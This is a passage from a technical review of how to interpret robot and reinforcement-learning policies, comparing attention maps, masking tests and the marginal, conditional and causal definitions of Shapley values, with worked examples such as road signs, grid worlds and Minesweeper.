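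The instruction did affect the policies' behavior. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated sentence, success on the Goal suite fell from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%. They could also use a linear classifier to accurately identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity, but this information rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

Attention was more useful in this study because Jiang and colleagues used more than a map from the actions to the image. They compared how much the text and the image contributed to the action, and found that the text contributed little. They also examined attention from the word for the requested object, and found that it could stay on the original object in the image. Both findings fit the robot's behaviour. A map from the action tokens alone might have been less helpful, because it would presumably have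 highlighted the object the robot was about to pick up and so appeared well grounded.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, use gradients to improve on raw attention, as Serrano and Smith had done for text classifiers. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and sets negative results to zero:

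relevance = max(0, gradient × weight)

The gradient depends on the value vectors, which the attention weight leaves out. In the earlier example of the two cars, the gradient of the braking score with respect to a car's weight is that car's value. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.09 for the car ahead and 0.5 for the car cutting in, which are their actual contributions to the score.

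Agrawal and colleagues applied this to Evo-1, a robot policy that starts from random numbers and refines them over 32 steps into a sequence of 50 actions. The method computes relevance at every step, averages the results, and combines them with relevance from the part of the network that processes the image and instruction. It explains the sum of the squared action outputs over all the steps, so the scores concern the size of the output rather than the choice of one movement over another. Because the method discards negative products, an input that makes the output smaller, such as an obstacle that slows the arm down, may receive no score.

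They tested the scores by letting the robot act on images with the highest-scored patches masked, or with only those patches kept. They chose the patches again at each new observation. For comparison, they used random regions and raw attention averaged over either the early layers or all layers. They ran the tests on LIBERO and on the 50 simulated tasks of another benchmark, Meta-World. A better map gives lower success rates in the masked rows below and higher ones in the kept rows.

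| Success rate (%) | Random regions | Raw attention, early layers | Raw attention, all layers | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10% masked | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, 30% masked | 49.2 | 17.0 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Meta-World, 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Meta-World, 50% kept | 29.6 | 41.4 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| LIBERO, 10% masked | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
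| LIBERO, 30% masked | 80.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| LIBERO, 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, 50% kept | 57.2 | 80.2 | 60.8 | 80.2 |

Raw attention is informative about which parts of an image an action depends on. In the 20 conditions that Agrawal and colleagues report, early-layer attention did better than choosing regions at random in 18, and all-layer attention did better in 15. On LIBERO, the robot still succeeded 80.5% of the time when they masked a random 30% of the image, but it almost always failed when they masked the 30% with the highest early-layer attention.

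The choice of layers made a large difference. With 30% of the image kept on LIBERO, the robot succeeded 56% of the time using early-layer attention and 17% using attention from all layers. Published heat maps often average over many layers and heads, and readers cannot tell whether a different average would be more faithful.

The best method also depended on the benchmark. Gradient weighting did much better than the other methods on Meta-World, except when the tests masked or kept nearly the whole image. On LIBERO, early-layer raw attention did better when the tests masked or kept only a small part of it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's two camera views may let the policy compensate for patches missing from one of them.

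The comparison somewhat favours gradient weighting, because the researchers tuned only that method. They chose its settings separately for each benchmark, using success rates from the same kind of masking and insertion test but with different random seeds. The raw-attention method kept its published setting. We don't know how much of gradient weighting's lead on Meta-World would remain with equal tuning. Even with tuning, it did not lead throughout on LIBERO.

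The maps also highlighted corners of the LIBERO images that were unrelated to the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of image transformers to store information about the whole scene in patches that contain little information of their own. If they are right, the network reads from the corner position even though the corner of the table doesn't matter. They expect masking the corner to have little effect, but they did not test this directly.

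### When two faithfulness tests disagree

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a one-step test. The robot acted on the intact image throughout. At each observation, they computed what the policy would have done with some patches masked or kept, and measured the distance between the two action sequences. With a good map, the distance should be large when patches are masked and small when they are kept.

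On Meta-World, raw attention did slightly better than gradient weighting in this test, although gradient weighting had done much better in the closed-loop test, where the robot acted on the altered images. Masking the top 40% of patches changed the actions by 19.0 for raw attention and 18.1 for gradient weighting. Across the partial masking and insertion levels, raw attention was slightly ahead in seven of eight comparisons.

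The two tests measure different things. The one-step distance adds up all the changes in the action sequence, whether or not they matter to the task. A large change in the path of an empty gripper may be harmless, while a small change at the moment of grasping can make the robot drop the object. The distance also appears to cover all 50 predicted actions, although the robot carries out only the first 15 before it takes a new observation. The closed-loop result also includes the effects of a changed action on the rest of the episode.

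The one-step test comes closer to measuring what an action depends on, and the closed-loop test comes closer to measuring what success depends on, so the appropriate test depends on the claim. A paper that reports only one can be accurate and still give the wrong impression of what the other would show. Tuning may also have contributed to the disagreement, since Agrawal and colleagues selected the settings for closed-loop success rather than one-step distance.

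*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) gives another reason to check gradient-based scores. Wulff and Cangelosi ran two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with an altered instruction. They then restored the internal activity from the run with the original instruction, one layer at a time, and measured how the prediction error changed. This method, called activation patching, is slow, so researchers often estimate its results with gradients.

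The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the effects of real interventions for GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.946), but hardly at all for π0.5 (r = 0.089). When Wulff and Cangelosi swapped direction words such as "left" and "right", the estimates for π0.5 tended to have the wrong sign. These results do not test GRAF-VLA, because Wulff and Cangelosi's method applies gradients to a layer's activity rather than to attention weights. But both methods use a gradient at one point to predict the effect of a larger change, and Agrawal and colleagues tested GRAF-VLA on only one policy.

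### Limits of masking and knockout

Interventions provide better evidence than maps, but their results depend on what replaces the missing input. When Shi and colleagues painted over the gripper in the background colour, π0.5's average success rate fell by 53 percentage points, compared with only 7 when they painted it black. They point out that a black patch can leave the outline visible. The policy may also react to the unfamiliar patch itself. A comparison with random regions, like the one in GRAF-VLA, helps account for that reaction because it alters the same amount of the image, but it is an imperfect control if the random patches are scattered and leave part of every object visible.

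The results for the background help check the common assumption that a policy does not depend on regions that are dim in its attention map. Liu and colleagues inferred from dim backgrounds in the WorldGuide maps that their model had "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Shi and colleagues did not test that model, but for the three policies whose results they averaged over all four suites, blacking out the background reduced success by 25 to 30 points. Coarse pixelation reduced it by only 3 to 8 points. A policy may therefore need the general layout of the background but not its detail. Some researchers now score image regions by the effect of altering them instead of using attention. *ActGaze* (2026) also uses such scores to train a policy where to look.

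Knockouts can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a drop in success doesn't prove that the task requires the blocked connection. Shi and colleagues blocked π0.5's text and image tokens from attending to each other while the network was processing its input, and success on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5% to zero. When they also blocked the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%. The text tokens had probably become abnormal without the image and were disrupting the actions.

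This double knockout leaves the action tokens with no access to the instruction. Success was still 70.5% on the Spatial suite but only 10.5% on the Goal suite, where the tasks share a scene and the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that these policies often infer the task from the scene. The double knockout also shows why the first one was hard to interpret. On LIBERO-10, the exchange between text and image was essential only when the action tokens could attend to the text, whereas on the Goal suite it was essential either way. Shi and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of necessity under a defined intervention and leave tests of sufficiency to future work.

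A small effect can be just as hard to interpret. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) note that if two components do the same job, removing either one may change little, even though removing both would do a lot of damage. Information can also move before the knockout takes effect. Blocking the instruction words while π0.5 generated its actions lowered its performance by only 1.3 percentage points on average, but the image tokens could already have picked up the instruction by then.

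## How is a Shapley value for an agent's action defined?

Shapley values, like masking, measure how the action changes when features are hidden, but they average the changes over every combination of hidden features. The calculation therefore needs a rule for what the policy does when features are missing. Researchers disagree about which rule is right, and the choice can determine whether a feature the policy never reads gets credit for an action.

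### Dividing an action's probability among features

Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do, so the second party to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, even though C has only two seats.

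For an agent, the players are the features of the current state and the payoff is the probability of an action. A coalition is the set of features that the calculation treats as known. The characteristic function, g(C), gives the probability of the action when only the features in coalition C are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C)]

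The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The second is the change in the action's probability when feature i becomes known. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature i makes, over all the orders in which the features could become known.

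Suppose the braking car brakes with probability 0.1 when it has no information about the state, 0.5 when it has only the pedestrian's distance, 0.3 when it has only its own speed, and 0.9 when it has both. If the distance is added first, it raises the probability by 0.4, and the speed then raises it by another 0.4. If the speed is added first, it raises the probability by 0.2, and the distance then raises it by 0.6. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 0.5 for the distance and 0.3 for the speed.

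Shapley values satisfy four axioms, which Beechey and colleagues restate for policies:

- **Efficiency:** The scores add up to the difference between the action's probability with every feature known and with none known. For the car, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9 − 0.1.
- **Linearity:** If an agent follows one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time, its scores are the same mixture of the two policies' scores.
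- **Symmetry:** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Nullity:** A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets a score of zero.

Because of efficiency, the scores sum to the difference between the action's probability and a reference level, not to the whole probability. If a car braked with probability 0.9 in every state, its scores for braking would sum to zero, however dangerous the situation.

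### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Shapley proved that his formula is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. Each axiom rules something out. Splitting the difference equally among the features, for example, would satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it would give credit to features that add nothing. (Beechey and colleagues state that nullity follows from the other three axioms, but the equal split is a counterexample.)

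The theorem applies to a characteristic function that someone has already chosen. Beechey and colleagues show how much this choice matters with the example of a car at a junction, where a road sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. The car turns right when it sees the whole sign. If it would turn at random with the arrow hidden, the arrow gets a score of 0.5 and the distance gets 0. If seeing "10 miles" alone would also make it turn right, each feature gets 0.25. The car behaves identically in both cases when it sees the whole sign, and both sets of scores satisfy every axiom.

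Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, go further, arguing that the calculation can be set up in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless as a justification. That seems slightly too strong, because the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the payoff of the same game. But citing the axioms doesn't justify a paper's scores unless the paper also defends its characteristic function.

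### What does a policy do when features are missing?

A trained policy network needs a number for every feature, and no number means "unknown". Setting a car's speed to zero, for example, would mean that the car is stationary. We therefore have to choose how to define the network's output without the speed, and there are four main options.

We could train a new policy for every subset of features, but n features would require 2ⁿ policies, or more than a million for 20 features. Beechey and colleagues add that training may fail to converge when the agent sees too little of the state. As in masking tests, a retrained policy may also not resemble the original.

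We could replace each missing feature with a fixed placeholder value, called a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi favour this method, which they call Baseline Shapley, and prove a separate uniqueness result for it that uses extra axioms and applies directly to the model. The resulting values explain why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the baseline. They therefore depend on the baseline, and sometimes no choice of baseline is compelling. Beechey and colleagues object that an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless it was trained to.

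**The marginal distribution.** We could keep the known features and fill in the others from states that the agent visits, whether or not those states match the known features. If p(s′) is how often the agent is in state s′, the probability of action a is:

g(C) = Σ p(s′) π(a | known features from s, the rest from s′)

**The conditional distribution.** We could average the policy's output over only those visited states that match the known features:

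g(C) = Σ p(s′ | known features of s) π(a | s′)

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional distribution. They prove that, among all policies that see only the features in C, the average under this distribution has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. This average can be hard to compute, so Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate it.

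### Two sensors that always agree

Most of the dispute concerns the marginal and conditional choices, and a small example shows how they differ. A car has two sensors that always agree, so the agent only visits the states (0,0) and (1,1), each half the time. The policy brakes exactly when sensor 1 reads 1 and does not use sensor 2. We want to explain why it brakes in state (1,1).

| Known | Probability of braking, marginal | Probability of braking, conditional |
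|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Sensor 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both sensors | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when sensor 2 alone is known. The marginal choice fixes sensor 2 at 1 and draws sensor 1 from all visited states, so half the time sensor 1 reads 1 and the car brakes. The conditional choice draws sensor 1 only from visited states in which sensor 2 reads 1. The only such state is (1,1), where the car always brakes.

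The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the sensors can be added. Under the marginal choice, sensor 1 raises the probability by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and sensor 2 never changes it, so sensor 1 scores 0.5 and sensor 2 scores 0. Under the conditional choice, whichever sensor comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25. Sensor 2 therefore gets half the credit even though the policy never uses it.

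This does not violate nullity, because that axiom concerns the characteristic function, not the network. In the conditional column, learning sensor 2's reading raises the probability of braking. Replacing missing readings with a placeholder would give different scores again. If the placeholder is 0, sensor 1 gets 1 and sensor 2 gets 0. If it is 1, hiding the sensors changes nothing, so both get 0.

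### The case for the marginal choice

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same arithmetic in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue against the conditional choice. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Our sensors agree because they both respond to the same pedestrian, but an experimenter can change one input number and leave the other alone, and these numbers cause the output. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and let the others vary as they normally do. This is the marginal choice, and it requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world.

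Janzing and colleagues aimed their argument at the popular SHAP software package. Its theory used the conditional distribution, but its code approximated this with the marginal distribution by assuming that features are independent. They argued that the code was right and the theory wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" the approximation. In their experiments on linear models, the marginal scores came closer to the correct attributions. This adds little to the argument, because they defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient multiplied by the feature's difference from its average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

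Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model fitted to real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The fitted model used only three of them, but the conditional choice also gave credit to the other seven. They worry that an auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute could find credit assigned to that attribute even when the model ignores it.

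They also point out that if the conditional average uses only recorded data and every reading in a state is unique, any one feature identifies the state completely, so all the features get the same score. This would often happen with an agent's continuous sensors unless the method also counted states that nearly match.

The road-sign example shows the same weakness. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that follows the arrows and ignores the distances. It visits two junctions, one with an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and one with an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. Under the conditional choice, the arrow and the distance get equal credit at both junctions, because either is enough to work out which way the car turns. Equal credit correctly describes the information each one provides, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which one the car was following.

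### The case for the conditional choice

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the marginal choice combines feature values into inputs that could never occur. In the two-sensor example, it needs the policy's response to state (0,1), which the agent never visits. We could work out that response only because we had defined the policy by a simple rule. A trained network's output there may be more or less arbitrary, as it may be for a masked image.

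Suppose a second network brakes exactly when sensor 2 reads 1. Both networks act the same way in every state the agent visits. The marginal scores are 0.5 and 0 for the first network and 0 and 0.5 for the second, so the explanations differ only because of states that never occur. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for both networks. Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage because conditional scores measure dependence on the information in a feature, not on the particular formula a model uses.

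Frye and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They fine-tuned a copy of it with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's recorded sex changed. The two networks made the same prediction for over 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex was zero for the copy, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks. They conclude that marginal scores can hide a model's dependence on sex.

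The copy probably did ignore the entry for sex, so a score of zero is correct. But its predictions were almost unchanged, presumably because other entries carry much of the same information. The zero is therefore not evidence that the copy treated men and women more equally.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recounts a case that is harder for the marginal side to answer. Researchers built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for all realistic inputs. They then changed how the models responded to unrealistic inputs until the marginal scores gave that feature no credit. So although the marginal choice guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model never reads, a feature with a score of zero may still influence the model's output.

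Splicing can also produce wrong explanations without any attempt to deceive. Frye and colleagues created data with 20 readings that normally agree, apart from some noise. In the outliers, the first five readings disagree with the rest. They trained a detector that identified the outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the highest scores to those five readings. With the marginal choice, the scores failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. With the conditional choice, they failed far less often. Splicing had broken the agreement between readings, so the detector was reacting to outliers that the calculation had created.

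Beechey and colleagues apply this objection to agents. Shapley values measure how behaviour changes as features become known, and the researchers argue that we can't interpret a change that comes from evaluating the policy in a state that does not exist. They also think that giving zero to unused features matters less than it seems, because neural networks tend to use every input to some degree. This second point is weaker, because a network might respond to sensor 2 only very slightly. The marginal choice would then give sensor 2 a tiny score, while the conditional choice would still give it about half the credit.

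### Explaining the network or explaining the behaviour

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are the right choice in general. They first considered people who had been refused a loan and wanted to know what to change. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features that the model did not use.

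Their second case involved a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it shared credit with genes that the model had left out. Chen and colleagues still consider the marginal choice better for most explanations, since the aim is usually to explain the model. The question is not fully settled, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both.

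The two choices agree when the features are independent. In the two-sensor example, suppose the sensors agree only 80% of the time, while each still reads 1 half the time. If we know only that sensor 2 reads 1, the conditional probability of braking is 0.8 instead of 1. The conditional scores for state (1,1) become 0.35 for sensor 1 and 0.15 for sensor 2, while the marginal scores stay at 0.5 and 0. If the sensors agree only half the time, they are independent, and both choices give 0.5 and 0.

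Being true to the data is more complicated for an agent, because its own actions help produce the data. A car that slows down near pedestrians will mostly visit states in which short distances go with low speeds, so its conditional score for speed partly reflects its earlier braking. If we put the same network on a different road, where distance and speed are related differently, the conditional scores can change even though the network has not. Marginal scores also depend on which states the agent visits, but they do not depend in this way on how the features are related.

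The better choice therefore depends on the claim. An engineer who can protect only one of the two sensors needs the marginal answer, because the car would still brake correctly if sensor 2 failed. The conditional answer reflects the fact that a safety monitor that sees only sensor 2 could still predict every braking decision. If a paper says that an action "depends on" a feature, readers will probably take it in the engineer's sense. The marginal choice fits that sense better, as long as the agent could encounter the spliced states.

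Recent work on agents tends to use the conditional definition. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) both do so. Earlier work mostly applied the SHAP package directly to a policy. Beechey and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that those papers had implicitly assumed independent features, because the package offered only marginal approximations. The history of SHAP shows that a paper's software may not compute the formula printed in the paper, so both are worth checking.

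### A robot that moves a lever

A causal version of the calculation uses knowledge of which features affect which others. It sets the known features by intervention, lets the effects spread to the features they influence, and leaves everything else as it was. Suppose sensor 2 copies sensor 1. Setting sensor 2 does not change sensor 1, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. If sensor 1 copies sensor 2 instead, setting sensor 2 also sets sensor 1, and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25. The causal version can therefore give a nonzero score to a feature the policy never reads, but only if that feature affects one the policy does read.

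*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares this version with the marginal one on a real robot arm. The policy, trained to move a lever from one angle to another, observes eight features: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It outputs four numbers, three to move the joints and one to open or close the gripper.

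For the causal version, they had to specify an order of influence. They put the target angle first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. This order mostly makes physical sense, since moving a joint changes the distance to the lever. They then explained three moments from the robot's test runs.

- While the robot was pushing the lever, both versions gave high scores to the lever's angle. The causal version generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and the marginal version gave more to the distances.
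- At the moment when the robot grasped the lever, the marginal version ranked the lever's angle as the most important feature, while the causal version ranked it lowest overall.
- While the robot was pulling the lever, the two distances made up more than half of the total marginal score for three of the four outputs. The causal version again favoured the joint angles.

Remman and colleagues call the low score at the grasp "curious", because the robot needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suggest that the causal version gave some of the credit to features earlier in the order. They also acknowledge that the order contained mistakes they could not avoid with their software. It implied that the joint angles affect the gripper opening, which is not necessarily true. The target angle affects none of the other features but still needed a place in the order, although judging by its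 scores, this seems to have done little harm.

They conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the policy. They did not test either ranking against the policy's behavior, for example by giving it a false lever angle at the moment of the grasp and checking whether its movements changed. The two versions also suit different questions. The marginal version correctly credits the distances if the network uses them. But for an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a joint were in a different position, the joint's effect on the distances should count too.

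### Actions that are quantities

The lever robot's outputs are continuous quantities, as is the force with which a real car brakes. A policy with continuous actions usually gives any exact value a probability of zero, so there is no probability to divide among the features. Beechey and colleagues therefore divide up the expected action. Many policies draw the action from a bell curve whose centre depends on the state, and the expected action is that centre. The formula and axioms stay the same, and there is still a choice between marginal and conditional averages. The scores are now in the units of the action, so a speed reading might add 200 newtons of braking force. If an action has several components, each component gets its own set of scores.

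Averaging actions does not work when their numbers are only labels. If a program codes "left" as 0, "brake" as 1 and "right" as 2, the average of left and right is "brake", which is meaningless. Beechey and colleagues made this point in 2023, and the solution is to explain each action's probability separately. Averaging is harmless when there are only two actions. Qian and colleagues give an example with actions coded as −1 and 1, where the average is another way of expressing the probability of choosing 1.

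An average action can be misleading even when the action is a real quantity, such as a steering angle. If a car steers sharply left in half of the matching states and sharply right in the other half, its expected action is to drive straight ahead, which it does in none of them. A feature may also get a score for changing an output without changing what the agent does. The lever robot closes its gripper whenever the fourth output is below zero. A feature that moves this output from −0.9 to −0.3 could get a large score, but the gripper would close either way.

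## Does the explanation concern the action, the return or the predicted return?

A feature can change which action an agent chooses without changing the return it can expect. The Shapley scores discussed so far all concern the action, but the formula can divide any number that depends on the features, including the return. Beechey and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and developed it into a fuller framework in 2025. Their approach, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), distinguishes explanations of behaviour (which action the agent chooses), outcomes (the return it can expect) and predictions (someone's estimate of that return).

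### Three characteristic functions

The three kinds of explanation use the same formula and differ only in the characteristic function, g. In explanations of behaviour, g(C) is the probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in coalition C. Beechey and colleagues use the conditional definition, which averages the policy over the visited states that match the known features.

For outcomes, g(C) is the expected return from state s when the agent lacks the other features in that state:

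g(C) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], with partial information in s and full information elsewhere

Whenever the agent is in s, it chooses its action using the behaviour probabilities for C. In every other state it follows its normal policy. Any change in the return must therefore come from acting differently in s. Calculating g(C) requires running or simulating this modified agent and recording the rewards it collects.

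For predictions, g(C) averages an estimate of the value function, v̂, over the matching states:

g(C) = Σ p(s′ | known features of s) v̂(s′)

Either the agent or an outside observer can make the estimate. Only the estimate is based on partial information, and the agent still follows its normal policy with all its usual inputs.

### Two junctions

The car in the road-sign example follows the arrows and ignores the distances. It turns right at the first junction (10 miles) and then left at the second (2 miles). Under the rewards set by Beechey and colleagues, the car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching its destination, with no discounting. The return is therefore 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also give 8, because that route is equally long. Turning right at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode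 with −1.

At the first junction, the arrow gets credit for the turn (0.5 or 0.25, depending on what the car would do without it) but none for the return, because the car collects 8 whichever way it goes.

A wrong turn does matter at the second junction, and the scores depend on what we assume the car does when it sees only part of the sign. Beechey and colleagues compare two assumptions. In one, the car turns at random unless it sees the arrow. In the other, it turns left if it sees either the arrow or the distance. A random turn gives an average return of 4, halfway between 9 and −1.

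| At the second junction | Car needs the arrow | Either reading is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Return knowing neither | 4 | 4 |
| Return knowing the arrow only | 9 | 9 |
| Return knowing the distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Return knowing both | 9 | 9 |
| Outcome score for the arrow | 5 | 2.5 |
| Outcome score for the distance | 0 | 2.5 |

SVERL's definition produces the right-hand column, while the marginal definition would produce the left-hand column in this example. The car sees "2 miles" only at the second junction, where it always turns left, so the conditional average of its policy given that distance is also a left turn. The distance therefore gets half the credit for the return, although the car never uses it. If someone painted over the distance on the sign, the car would still turn left and collect 9. An outcome score describes a hypothetical policy that imitates the original as closely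 as the known features allow, and a real agent with a missing input may act differently.

Explaining the predicted return gives different scores again. The average return over the two junctions is 8.5. At the first junction, a forecaster can predict a return of 8 from either reading alone, so the estimate falls by 0.5 and each feature gets −0.25. At the second junction, the estimate rises to 9 and each feature gets +0.25. The scores for distance make sense even though the car ignores it, because a longer distance goes with a lower return.

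Under SVERL's definitions, the arrow at the first junction therefore scores 0.25 for the turn, 0 for the return and −0.25 for the predicted return. If a paper only called the arrow "important", readers could not tell whether it was important to the turn, the return or the predicted return.

The example also shows a problem with global explanations. The car visits the two junctions equally often, so the prediction scores of −0.25 and +0.25 average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour and prediction scores always average to zero under their definition, because the reference level is itself an average over the states the agent visits. Outcome scores need not average to zero, and the arrow's scores of 0 and 2.5 average 1.25.

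### When knowing more lowers the return

An outcome score can be negative even for an agent that acts perfectly. Beechey and colleagues describe a small grid world in which each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10. The agent's position has two features, x and y. From one square, the best route is three moves north, for a return of 7.

If the agent knows neither coordinate there, it moves north with probability 6/7. Otherwise it tries to move east, stays where it is, loses a point and has to choose again, still knowing neither coordinate. Its expected return is 6.83. If it knows only x, it always moves north and its return is 7. If it knows only y, it may confuse the square with a neighbouring one where east is correct, and its expected return falls to 6.5. Averaging over the two orders in which the coordinates can be added gives x a score of about 0.33 and y a score of about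 −0.17.

The score for y is negative because y misleads the agent when it doesn't know x, a situation that may never arise in practice. Once the agent knows x, it collects 7 with or without y, so removing y wouldn't help.

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also calculated global scores for a grid of this kind by hiding the coordinates in every state. Both scores were positive, 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

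### Tic-Tac-Toe, Mastermind and Minesweeper

In a Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake. A loss gives −1 and a draw gives 0. The opponent threatens to complete a line, and the agent has to block it by marking the bottom-centre square. The opponent's two marks in that line get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose by failing to block.

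The prediction scores are zero for all nine squares. With perfect play, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is zero in every position and no square helps forecast it. The scores correctly explain the forecast, but someone who took them as the agent's reasons would conclude that no square mattered in a position where one move decides the game.

The Mastermind example uses a two-letter code made from A and B. The agent has three guesses and loses a point for each wrong one. Its first guess is AA, which is as good as any other. The empty bottom row of the board, where the guess will go, gets large positive scores for behaviour and no score for the outcome. It gets large negative scores for the prediction, because an empty board means the agent still has to find the code.

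The agent then receives a clue that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue gets positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it helps the agent by ruling out other codes. Its prediction score is negative because the agent's prospects are worse than after a clue of zero, which would have left only one possible code.

The largest example is a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper with two hidden mines and about 175,000 states. One square gets the highest behaviour and outcome scores both before and after the agent opens it. Beechey and colleagues explain that only this square's number settles where the second mine is. This explanation fits the position after the square is opened better than the one before, when the agent can't yet see the number.

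In the second position, the unopened squares that hide mines have negative outcome scores. Beechey and colleagues guessed that knowing a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They checked this against the behaviour scores, which were positive as expected. But in 2023 they had also found a mined square, in the first position, that didn't get a negative outcome score even though knowing it was unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The same knowledge raised the probability of the best move by much more. You can't tell from an outcome score how a feature affects the return, so guesses about this need a separate check.

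### What was wrong with earlier explanations

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues called earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning "incorrect or incomplete". They objected mainly to explaining the value function and to explaining only the policy.

They illustrate the first with a grid in which moving north is always best. The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above it, so the average estimate is 8.5. For an agent in the bottom row, learning the row lowers the estimate to 8, so the row gets a score of −0.5. Yet the agent would move north and get a return of 8 whether or not it knew the row. Shapley values of the value function don't reflect this because their calculation leaves out how the agent would act with less information.

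Shapley values of the policy do reflect this, but they don't show whether the change in behaviour affects the outcome. In one square of another grid, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best move, but the two have equal outcome scores because x also raises the probability of the worst move.

The 2025 paper is less critical of the value-function scores. It accepts them as valid explanations of predictions, but not of behaviour or performance. It reviews 11 earlier papers that applied the SHAP package to agents. Three explained a value function, eight explained a policy, and none explained the return.

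Prediction scores do not always explain actions, as the Tic-Tac-Toe example shows, but people confuse the two because the scores sometimes match the agent's behaviour. Beechey and colleagues describe a game in which the agent's goal is to make two dice add up to at least 10, and it can re-roll either or both. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. In every state, a die has a negative prediction score exactly when the policy re-rolls it. With a three and a six, for example, the scores are −0.22 and 0.23.

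### Traffic signals, power grids and a drone

Some earlier applications described their scores accurately. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a policy on real traffic data to choose among 11 signal phases at a roundabout. They used SHAP to estimate how road detectors affected the selected phase and concluded that this can give "meaningful explanations" of a complex policy's decisions. Both the scores and the claim concern the policy's behaviour. The scores do not show which detectors a city needs. If two phases would clear the traffic equally well, a detector that determines which one the policy selects could get a high score and still be unnecessary.

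Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, also say their method can explain the agent's policy. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the return that would follow each action. Beechey and colleagues classify Schreiber and colleagues' scores as explanations of the value function. If this is right, the scores share the weakness that Huber and colleagues noted in estimates of return, which is that they mix the value of the situation with the value of the action.

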